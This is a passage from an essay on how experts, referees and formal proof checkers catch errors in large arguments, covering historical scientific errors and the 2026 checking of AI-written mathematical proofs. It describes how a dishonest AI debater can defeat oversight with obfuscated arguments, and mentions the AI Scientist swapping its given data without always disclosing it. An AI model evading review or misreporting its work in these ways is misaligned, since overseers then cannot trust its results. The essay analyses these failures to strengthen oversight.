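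Confidence plausibly carries over, since the internists in Meyer's study were almost as confident on hard cases as on easy ones. It remains a hypothesis that experts do worse than novices, but the paper's remedy does not depend on it. The paper proposes "epistemic auditors", who would check only whether an expert's methods apply to the problem, and not the expert's own subject. In the water report, an auditor would check the points where one field's argument relies on another's.

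### Five parts and four joints

An invented calculation shows how much the joints can matter. Suppose that specialists catch 80% of the errors in their own parts of the water report, and that reviewers catch 20% of the errors at its four joints, which nobody is responsible for. If an error is equally likely to be in any of the nine places, the chance that someone catches it is

(5 × 80% + 4 × 20%) / 9 ≈ 53%

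About three-quarters of the errors that get through are at the joints. The table compares two ways of adding reviewers.

| Reviewers | Caught in the parts | Caught at the joints | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist per part | 80% | 20% | 53% |
| Two specialists per part | 96% | 20% | 62% |
| One specialist per part, and one person for the joints | 80% | 60% | 71% |

Doubling the specialists takes five more people, and the 96% holds only if the two specialists on each part make independent mistakes. Adding one person to check the connections between the parts helps more, even if that person catches only 60% of the errors there. The 80% is also optimistic, since reviewers in the planted-error trials found at most about a third of the serious errors.

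The result depends on where the errors are and how the argument is structured. If a share *q* of the errors lies at the joints, reviewers catch 80% − 60% × *q* of all errors. They would catch 74% of an AI system's errors if a tenth were at the joints, and 32% if four-fifths were. The water report is a chain, but if each of its five parts depended on all the others, it would have ten joints, and reviewers would catch 40% of errors spread evenly over the parts and joints.

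AI-written research can also fail between stages of the work, as when the AI Scientist replaced the data it had been given and did not always disclose this. A referee could approve such a paper's method and arithmetic even though its results no longer described the original data.

### Two proofs too large for one reader

Mathematicians have faced proofs that no single person could check. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof that the list of these building blocks is complete runs to more than 10,000 pages, in several hundred articles by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished. But one case, the quasithin groups, relied on a manuscript of about 800 pages that its author had never completed. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith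 filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

The list itself turned out to be right. In terms of Hardwig's example, D believed that B knew *n*, but B did not. All the work was in one branch of mathematics, so such a mistake can happen even when everyone involved shares a vocabulary.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture combined more than one kind of expertise. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that joined a long geometrical text to three large bodies of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who did most of their work in a three-year seminar. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that they finally "became exhausted and quit". The referees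 reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not check all of the code. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

The referees had checked many specific claims in detail and found each one essentially correct, but the proof still had a gap. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the proof treated certain regions as simple polygons and said that this lost no generality, but did not fully justify that step. The step links the special case the proof goes on to establish with the general case the theorem needs, so sampling claims about either case would not reveal the problem. Hales noticed the gap while rewriting the proof. Closing it took about 13 pages of new argument, and the referees' confidence in the theorem turned out to be justified.

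Hales had by then given up on referees and started a project called Flyspeck to write the proof in a formal language, so that a small program could check every step. Flyspeck took about 20 person-years of work and finished in 2014. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, report correcting hundreds of small errors along the way. They formalised a rewritten proof, so their work does not show that the original was free of errors.

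The Flyspeck team wrote out definitions and the statements of lemmas in advance, so that a group in Munich, Hanoi or Pittsburgh could prove a lemma without understanding the rest of the proof. The full proof was too large for one session of the software, which instead checked that the Kepler conjecture follows if two other results hold. One was a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, which the team proved separately. The other was that a list of possible counterexamples is complete, which they proved in a different proof system. Someone still had to confirm that the statement proved in one system was the one assumed in the other, and that the final statement really was the Kepler conjecture. Hales recalls struggling with subtle differences between three libraries for handling lists.

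The same method could catch the water report's confusion of an average with a maximum if someone wrote both figures in a formal language, but it could not show that the treatment plant works as the report describes.

### Errors that nobody can locate

The gap in the Kepler proof was in a definite place, so a careful reader could find it. Arguments can also contain errors that even a capable opponent cannot locate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The judge cannot check the whole argument, so the debaters narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can settle. This works only if the honest debater can find the flawed claim.

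An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither debater can find the mistake. The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns little from this claim.

For example, suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime and supports this with three smaller claims: it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 92. The last claim is false, because 89 divides 8,633. An opponent can discover this when the number is so small. If the number had 1,000 digits, a quick test could show that it is not prime without producing a factor. An honest opponent would then know that one of the smaller claims is false, but finding out which would take as much work as factoring the number, which is practically impossible.

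Errors can go unnoticed in a long argument even when no one is trying to hide them. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020) calculates that if each step of a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely to be wrong than right. If 700 specialists each checked a different step and were 99.9% sure of it, all of them would be well calibrated and none would have a reason to object, but the proof would have only about a 50% chance of being right.

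Theorists have looked for forms of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the error in its opponent's argument. One approach applies to arguments that the honest debater can write out in steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to write even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters then have to break the problem into smaller pieces and explore only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

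*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent does not have to say which part of an argument is false. One debater, the prover, divides the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose a prover defends the false claim that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. If the estimator gives each of these claims a 99.5% probability and treats them as independent, the probability that all 1,000 are true is below 1%. Neither debater knows where the factor is, so the prover cannot point to a probability that is badly wrong.

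The proof that this kind of debate works assumes that the two debaters have similar computing power and that the judge is reliable on the smallest claims. It also assumes stability, meaning that the right answer has a supporting argument whose conclusion holds up under small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A chain of 100 claims that must all be true is unstable. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each has a 99% chance, it is only 37% likely. A true conclusion that rests on such a chain could therefore lose the debate. The theorem is about idealised debaters and does not establish how many real arguments are stable.

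Reviewers can still ask for stable arguments, whose conclusions stay correct even if one step contains an error. Each step of the water report depends on the one before, so one error can make its conclusion wrong. Daily samples from the town's taps would give evidence that does not depend on the engineer, the hydrologist or the chemist, and would show a two-week peak that a yearly average hides.

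## False work that expert communities accepted, and how it was exposed

Samples from the town's taps could show that the water report is wrong without anyone finding the mistake in it. Evidence from outside the argument also exposed several famous errors in science. Those errors bear on the case for relying on experts, which assumes that a community of readers will catch what two or three referees miss. The table lists eight works that experts or editors accepted.

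| Work | Who accepted it | Why it persuaded | How long it stood | What exposed it, and who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, 1879 | A leading journal and prominent mathematicians | A simple method that handled nearly every case | 11 years | A map on which the method fails, drawn by Percy Heawood |
| A key lemma by Voevodsky, 1993 | Groups that studied it and built on it | A trusted author and familiar-looking steps | About 7 years | A line-by-line check for lectures, by Voevodsky and a colleague |
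| A theorem by Kapranov and Voevodsky, about 1990 | A journal, and the authors themselves | The same | About 8 years, or 23 until Voevodsky agreed | A counterexample by Carlos Simpson |
| Schön's physics papers, 1998 to 2001 | *Science*, *Nature* and other journals | Spectacular results from a famous laboratory | Up to 4 years | Identical graphs for different experiments, noticed by other physicists |
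| The Surgisphere papers, 2020 | *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* | An urgent question and a huge dataset | 13 and 34 days | Implausible numbers and a refusal to share data, after outside scientists and journalists asked questions |
| The Bogdanov theses and papers, 1999 to 2002 | Examiners and several physics journals | The right vocabulary | Up to 3 years | Physicists who read them after a rumour of a hoax |
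| Sokal's article, 1996 | The editors of *Social Text* | The author's credentials and a welcome conclusion | About 3 weeks | Sokal's own confession |
| Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, 2012 | A journal, and a group of close readers | The author's reputation | Unsettled after 14 years | Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix disputed one step in 2018 |

### Flaws in proofs

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published his proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. He showed that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours, and argued that one could remove this country, colour the rest, and put it back. If its neighbours used all four colours, Kempe freed one by swapping two colours in part of the map. For example,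 he would start from a red neighbour, find all the countries connected to it through a chain of red and green countries, and exchange red and green among them.

Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map relies on swapping colours between countries. A country with five neighbours may require two swaps. Each is harmless alone, but making both can leave two adjacent countries the same colour. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map of 25 countries on which this happens. Kempe conceded the error and said he could not repair it.

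At least one person, the journal editor William Story, had read the proof closely before then. He published a note beside it that dealt with cases Kempe had overlooked, but he missed the serious flaw. The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, which also stood for 11 years before a reader found the gap in it. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer and Kempe's chains. So nobody could have found a map that needed five colours, and only someone who examined the proof could have found the flaw.

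Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal in 2002 for work that drew on a paper he had written about ten years earlier. According to his 2014 essay, several groups of mathematicians had studied that paper in seminars and used it without noticing a mistake. He discovered it in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A key lemma was false as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker one that was enough for the applications.

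Voevodsky's other error lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov. Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so other mathematicians could not tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample. Voevodsky believed until 2013 that the theorem was right. Simpson was like an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, though nobody was trying to hide anything.

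Voevodsky concluded that a trusted author's technical argument that resembles arguments known to be correct is "hardly ever checked in detail". He spent much of the rest of his career on mathematics that a computer can check. Readers had relied on reputation most where checking was hardest, which fits Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's finding that an author's name matters to mathematicians who still have doubts after reading an argument.

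### Data that no reader had seen

At Bell Labs, Jan Hendrik Schön reported making transistors and superconductors from organic materials. His best results would have opened a way to electronics built from single molecules. In 2001 he was publishing a paper about every eight days. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce his results. These failures did not expose him, because each group could blame its own technique and few journals publish reports of failed experiments.

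In 2002 Jan Hendrik Schön's colleagues at Bell Labs, and then the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen, noticed the same graphs in different papers of his. Even the random noise matched, though he had supposedly run the experiments on different materials or at different temperatures. A committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford asked for the original records. Schön had kept no laboratory notebooks and said he had deleted the data files because his computer lacked space. The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined.

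A referee who read only one of these papers could not have seen this, because the evidence lay in comparing them. The papers were also plausible physics. A paper published in *The Lancet* on 22 May 2020 was plausible too. It linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to more deaths among Covid-19 patients, using records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals supplied by a small American company called Surgisphere. Three days later the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

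Scientists then compared the paper's numbers with what they knew from other sources. The paper reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date, and its patients on different continents were suspiciously alike. More than 100 researchers and doctors signed an open letter asking for the data. Surgisphere refused to give its records to independent auditors, and three of the four authors asked for a retraction. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data, about heart disease in Covid-19 patients.

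Surgisphere's paper was retracted after only 13 days because it was one of the most closely read papers in the world that week. The referees had evaluated an analysis of a dataset they had not seen, and at least three of the four authors had not seen it either. In both cases the conclusion could have been true, and the decisive evidence came from requesting the raw data.

### Papers that few people understood

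Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twins who presented science programmes on French television, received doctorates from the University of Burgundy in 1999 and 2002. They also published five papers in physics journals, about the state of the universe at the Big Bang. In October 2002 the physicist Max Niedermaier emailed a colleague, suggesting that the work was a deliberate spoof. Niedermaier later admitted that he had not read the papers. The email circulated, and physicists examined the work publicly on an internet forum.

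In one paper, the Bogdanov brothers claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings is always aligned with the initial singularity, the point at which the universe began. The mathematical physicist John Baez asked them what this meant. After several rounds of clarification, he concluded that it amounted to saying that any plane contains a point. The brothers denied that the papers were a hoax, but their answers to precise questions convinced hardly anyone that the work had scientific value.

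The people who approved the work were qualified. Roman Jackiw of MIT, who had approved Igor Bogdanov's thesis, told the *New York Times* it contained many points he did not understand, but that its ideas "could possibly make sense". Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's, later said he had read it quickly and indulgently and had been completely mistaken. One of the supervisors said he was not an expert in everything the thesis covered, and had judged the parts in his own specialty to be good enough.

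An expert who rejected whatever they could not follow would have stopped these theses. Jackiw noticed that he did not understand what he was reviewing, but approved it anyway. At least one referee, Eli Hawkins, did reject a paper, telling the *Journal of Physics A* that it was hard to say where one error ended and the next began. The other papers were still published, because an author rejected by one journal can submit to another and needs only one set of lenient referees.

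Alan Sokal's hoax is weaker evidence about experts, because no physicist saw his article before it was published. Sokal, a physicist, sent the cultural studies journal *Social Text* an article full of deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity, which argued that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. The journal did not use outside referees at the time. The editors asked for cuts, which Sokal refused to make. They later said they had thought the article poorly written but had taken it as a scientist's sincere attempt to engage with their field. The hoax shows how much credentials can influence editors who cannot judge the content.

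### A proof that specialists could not settle

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. He said they proved the abc conjecture, which concerns positive whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The conjecture compares *c* with *d*, the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *d* is 210, much larger than *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, *d* is only 6. The conjecture states that for any ε greater than 0, *c* exceeds *d* to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

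The papers relied on new terminology and on years of Mochizuki's earlier work. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that Mochizuki was responsible for convincing other mathematicians, and that they had no duty to try to understand him. Project LANA (2026) is an international group of just over ten mathematicians trying to check the theory in the proof language Lean. It reports that Mochizuki's colleagues in Kyoto then ran seminars and wrote surveys, while many outsiders could not tell which steps they would need to check.

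In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the theory with Mochizuki in Kyoto for several days. They then reported a serious defect in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and said that small changes would not save the proof. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating distinct objects as the same. His own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Most of the doubters outside his circle remained unconvinced.

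The disputed step compares two ways of calculating one quantity. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the comparisons they thought the argument needed, and showed that following it by two routes gave different scales. Correcting for the difference would weaken the final inequality too much to prove the conjecture. Project LANA agrees that this diagram fails, but concludes that Mochizuki's argument does not use it, so the diagram does not refute the proof. By the group's analysis, Corollary 3.12 depends on whether two differently constructed maps can be made to coincide, which the group calls "not manifestly false" but has not proved.

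The group needed a year of intensive meetings, from February 2025 to February 2026, to state that question precisely, even though core member Yuichiro Hoshi works at Mochizuki's institute and knows the theory well. Two other core members had led an earlier Lean project that began with a challenge from Scholze, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026).

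Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, maintains that the logic of his theory is simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. He says that mathematicians will not study his papers until they are confident that the theory is right, and cannot gain that confidence without studying them. His Lean code for the disputed step is still a skeleton. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, and that Scholze and Stix recognised the problem but wrongly inferred that the structures the proof needs cannot exist.

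The mathematical physicist Peter Woit takes the third position, concluding in *Various and Sundry* (2026) that the journal published "a proof with a gap" and that refereeing failed. A reader objected that Project LANA locates the difficulty differently from Scholze and Stix. Woit answered that it is the same step, and that Mochizuki has never given a convincing argument for it. He calls this a non-expert opinion and adds that the experts he used to consult now consider the dispute a waste of time.

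ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that, as of July 2026, the group could not yet tell whether the gap was real or whether its members did not understand the theory well enough. It appears to have reached no later verdict by early December. By O'Neil's standard, this uncertainty would mean there is not yet a proof, because a proof must convince other mathematicians. The journal's referees evidently used a different standard.

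### How much reading contributed

Apart from Mochizuki's proof, this section covers seven works, and experts exposed three of them by reading the argument. Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's method, Voevodsky and Deligne found the false lemma, and physicists found the flaws in the Bogdanovs' papers after a rumour prompted them to look. A counterexample disproved the other theorem, duplicated graphs exposed Schön's fraud, outside statistics and a request for data exposed Surgisphere, and Sokal revealed his own hoax.

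Formal checking exposed none of the seven cases. Voevodsky turned to it after his errors were found. It has helped in Mochizuki's case, though, because both sides had to write down exactly what the disputed step requires when preparing the argument for Lean.

How false work was exposed depended on what was wrong with it. Reviewers can find a bad inference in a proof by reading it, but reading could not have revealed Schön's or Surgisphere's fabrications with any certainty, because the graphs and tables were consistent with the conclusions. A flaw in a proof is also harder to notice when the conclusion is true, as in Kempe's case, because there are no counterexamples to the conclusion to draw attention to the flaw.

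None of the seven exposures came from the referees or editors who had approved the work, partly because the community never gets to accept an error that referees catch. Exposure needed someone with a motive to look. Heawood was working on the theorem, Deligne was taking notes, and the critics of the *Lancet* paper included people whose own trials it had disrupted. A paper that nobody uses may never have such a reader.

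### Errors that nobody has exposed

A list of exposed errors doesn't show how many remain, and it makes expert communities seem faster at finding errors than they are. Suppose that mathematicians publish 100 flawed proofs in one year. Fifty are conspicuous, each with a 30% chance of exposure every year, and fifty are obscure, each with a 1% chance. After 20 years, readers will have exposed about 59 of them, more than half of those within the first three years. About 41 will still stand, nearly all of them obscure. A historian who looked only at the exposed proofs would conclude that the community corrects itself quickly.

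The famous cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because people remember scandals better than ordinary corrections. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions uncovered a serious gap within months. Wiles repaired it with Richard Taylor and published the proof in 1995. Referees and colleagues presumably catch many other errors before publication, but nobody compiles them, so the eight works above cannot show how often expert communities detect false work.

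Planted-error trials and Bohannon's fake cancer paper avoid both biases because the researchers knew what they had planted, but they test referees over weeks and don't show how a community performs over decades. A complete batch of papers would be a better guide. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. At least three of the 722 were therefore flawed, and that figure will be more informative once somebody reports how many of the others specialists have read in full.

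Formal checking can also sample errors in published proofs without waiting for a motivated reader to find them. The small errors that Hales's group corrected while formalising the Kepler proof did not threaten the result. Most errors remaining in other published proofs may be harmless too, but a single proof that was already famous and under suspicion is a poor sample of the literature.

### What carries over to AI-written work

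Polished writing is the feature of these cases that applies most directly to AI. The Bogdanovs' papers passed because they used the vocabulary of their field, and current AI systems do this far better than the Bogdanovs did. Woit describes a physics paper, written almost entirely by AI, that drew conclusions about quantum field theory from a new mathematical counterexample and reached a preprint server less than 15 hours after the counterexample appeared online. He considers the paper worthless, but not obviously distinguishable from many others in that part of physics. He is partly criticizing the field, as he did in 2002, when he blamed its falling standards of coherence for the Bogdanovs' success. In fields where readers already tolerate papers they cannot follow, AI can produce many more of them.

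The problem of volume also applies to AI. Schön averaged a paper every eight days, which was remarkable for a person but would be slow for a machine. More than 100 people signed the letter about Surgisphere, but scientists cannot give that much attention to every paper. As AI multiplies the number of papers, more errors will get little scrutiny, like those in the obscure half of the invented example.

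People will also still hope for particular results. Schön reported what physicists had hoped to see, and mathematicians expected the four-colour theorem to be true. A company that hopes its new model is safe to release has a similar reason to accept an argument that it is. Readers can come to trust an AI system with a good record, as they trusted Voevodsky, and check its next argument less closely.

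Reviewers can also expose false work by questioning its author. Baez's questions showed that the Bogdanovs could not explain their own claims, and the committee's questions showed that Schön had no records. An AI system, unlike most authors, will answer questions at any hour, and reviewers can ask it to expand a step or write it in Lean. But its answers are weaker evidence of how it produced the work. A system that no longer has access to its discarded runs may give a plausible account of an experiment it cannot remember, so the logs are better evidence than its answers. Questions may also fail to settle a dispute, as with the disputed step in Mochizuki's argument, which remains unsettled after eight years of them.

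An AI system has no career to lose. Schön lost his job, and the University of Konstanz later revoked his doctorate. The threat of such penalties did not stop him, though it may deter others. People who submit AI-written work do risk their reputations, but an author who has not checked a paper can be honestly wrong about it, and colleagues tend to forgive honest mistakes.

Exposing one mistake may uncover more false work when an AI system wrote it than when a person did. After Schön's fraud came to light, his co-authors and the journals had to go back through his papers, and they retracted many of them. One model can write thousands of papers for different people, so finding a mistake typical of that model in one paper is a reason to check all the others. Readers can do this only if authors disclose which model they used and somebody keeps a record of the mistakes.

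## Mathematicians checking AI proofs in 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved many mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, and mathematicians had to decide whether to believe the proofs. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of expert review, because the reviewers were qualified but could not have written the arguments themselves. However, nobody planted or counted the errors beforehand, so the cases do not give a reliable detection rate. The table lists the main cases, most of which appear in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

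| Month | Result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Proofs of ten lemmas in the First Proof test | Specialists read them |
| May | A disproof of Erdős's conjecture on equal distances between points | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| July | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | A proof checker confirmed it within a day |
| August | Ten results from OpenAI | Lean, plus 18 written assessments |
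| September | A proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force | About 230,000 lines of Lean |
| October | 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | Lean for some, volunteers for others |
| November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines of Lean |

The July result was the easiest to check. According to the Jacobian conjecture, certain polynomial maps can always be reversed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, found a formula for a map in three dimensions that meets the conjecture's condition but sends different points to the same place. Anyone can confirm this by computing one determinant and substituting the points into the formula, but most of the other results had no such quick check.

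### One wrong proof out of six

In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own research as the first problems in First Proof. They had already solved the problems, so in this case the experts could compare the AI's work with their own solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February.

According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. By 20 February, after the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, it had concluded the proof was wrong. It still thought at least five other proofs had a high chance of being correct. So one in six of the proofs it had thought likely correct was wrong, although six is a very small sample.

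Before approving the proofs, OpenAI's staff picked the best of several attempts for some problems, and they asked the model to expand steps that experts had found hard to verify. Outsiders corrected the company within a week, but they had only ten problems to read, a great deal of public interest, and organisers who knew the answers. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia attempted the same lemmas, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions, which suggests that specialists did not always agree, even about a single lemma.

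### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of the ten results. Three results had only one assessment each, and the 18 assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers. The two auditors also organised the project and wrote some of the assessments, so they were partly judging their own work.

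The assessments report no surviving confirmed error in any main result. This is weak evidence of how many errors such reviewers catch, because Lean had already accepted proofs of all ten results and there was probably no false theorem to find. The assessments are more informative about false alarms.

In one assessment, the auditors objected to a formula in a proof about quantum games. The formula averaged the probabilities of failing in each game, with a bar over a letter marking failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the auditors saw the probability of success. Their objection was sound for the altered formula and could even have produced a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. A reviewer who uses software to extract text from manuscripts can make the same mistake in any field with its own notation.

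Another result bounds the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki recorded the result as "verification incomplete" rather than average the two recommendations. The case for relying on experts requires reviewers to withhold approval from steps they cannot follow, as the more critical reviewer did here.

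Other mathematicians tested the August results in their own work. One result shows that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately, and a later paper proved a stronger version. If the later proof is right and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's theorem follows without anyone reading OpenAI's argument. A second researcher independently refuted a conjecture that OpenAI had also refuted, but found only one pair of counterexamples, while OpenAI had claimed infinitely many. That work confirms that the conjecture is false but doesn't test the claim of infinitely many counterexamples. Some of these follow-up papers also relied on AI.

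The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio used a third result to construct new examples. Scientific American reports that he and his colleagues read the proof as they would a person's, and found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. They could trace and reuse the idea because they understood it, and verifying the proof in Lean would not have enabled them to do that.

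### 722 manuscripts in October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, cites OpenAI's figure of an average of three hours per result in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

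OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Within days the company had revised fourteen manuscripts. It had formalised the main result in Lean for 300 of the remaining 719, about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

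Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions amount to 2.4% of the release. Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, written in November, gives the same figures. No later total of corrections seems to be public. The 2.4% is a minimum, and a group at Stanford found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts it checked.

### A program that looks for errors

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes OSVerify, which the Stanford group had built. OSVerify splits a written proof into two parts, then splits each part again. One model examines the whole proof and each part for possible errors. A second model judges each proposed error 16 times, classifying it each time as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the second model classifies any single error as serious often enough.

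The researchers tested OSVerify on proofs that people had already judged right or wrong. They used weak models to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the checker. The table shows what share of flawed proofs OSVerify detects when it may wrongly reject at most 5% of sound ones. For comparison, the table also includes a method in which one of the same models votes 16 times on the whole proof.

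| Proofs | Voting on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, a set of proofs written by AI | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The First Proof set had 94 solutions, of which 59 were wrong. If an expert read only the solutions passed by the version of OSVerify without the extra training, there would be about 58 to read. Around 25 of those would still be wrong, or 43% compared with 63% in the full set. The filter saves time, but the expert still cannot assume that a proof is right because OSVerify passed it. The real saving may be smaller, because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they used to measure the results.

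They then ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven of OpenAI's preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. It found a mathematical mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived after revision. The eleven were a selection of prominent results. If they had been a random sample of the release, finding mistakes in all of them would imply with 95% confidence that at least three-quarters of the manuscripts contained a mistake, but because they weren't, the true share could be higher or lower.

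It is less clear whose review failed. According to the paper, OpenAI's internal models overlooked the mistakes, while Liu, one of the OSVerify researchers, writes in one place that the internal review missed them. People may never have read those passages closely. A better documented case is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory open for more than 50 years. Liu and the proof's other human authors had read an early draft, and other AI systems had reviewed it twelve times, but all of them missed an error that OSVerify found.

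In these cases people confirmed errors that a machine had pointed out, which may be much easier than finding them. On First Proof, a model had a 68% chance of ranking a bad case as worse than a good one when it judged whole proofs, and a 90% chance when it judged specific proposed errors. Nobody has run the same comparison on mathematicians. If the result holds for them, an expert with a negative competence margin for a whole proof might still have a positive one for a single suspicious line.

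### Errors in everybody's papers

The mathematical literature already contained mistakes before AI-written proofs began to appear in it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from mathematical preprints and searched for counterexamples. The researchers classified the counterexamples by severity, counting an error as major if a central claim needed reworking.

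| | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error | 30% | 16% |
| Major error | 6% | 1.5% |

The last figure represents only two papers. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 1% of the time. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

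Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had begun to run their own AI checks before posting. But more than a quarter of the newer papers acknowledged using AI, and models may be worse at finding errors in AI-written arguments. So the literature may be improving, or its errors may be getting harder for this kind of checker to find. Carefully reading a sample of the newer papers by hand would help show which. The checking method would also miss errors like Kempe's, where the theorem is true but the proof is faulty.

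### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of the proof's length or whether a person or an AI wrote it. The kernel would have rejected a proof containing October's sign error.

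The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. A statement that does not match is called a misformalisation. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous open conjecture that infinitely many pairs of different primes are at most 2 apart, and writes the condition as *p* − *q* ≤ 2. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 7 equals 0. Every pair with the smaller prime first therefore meets the condition, so the statement is trivial to prove and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

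In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), the computer scientist Brando Miranda argues that people still have to check a theorem's statement, but that this is a far smaller task than checking its proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages but its statement takes one line, so a person need only check the line. Miranda accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

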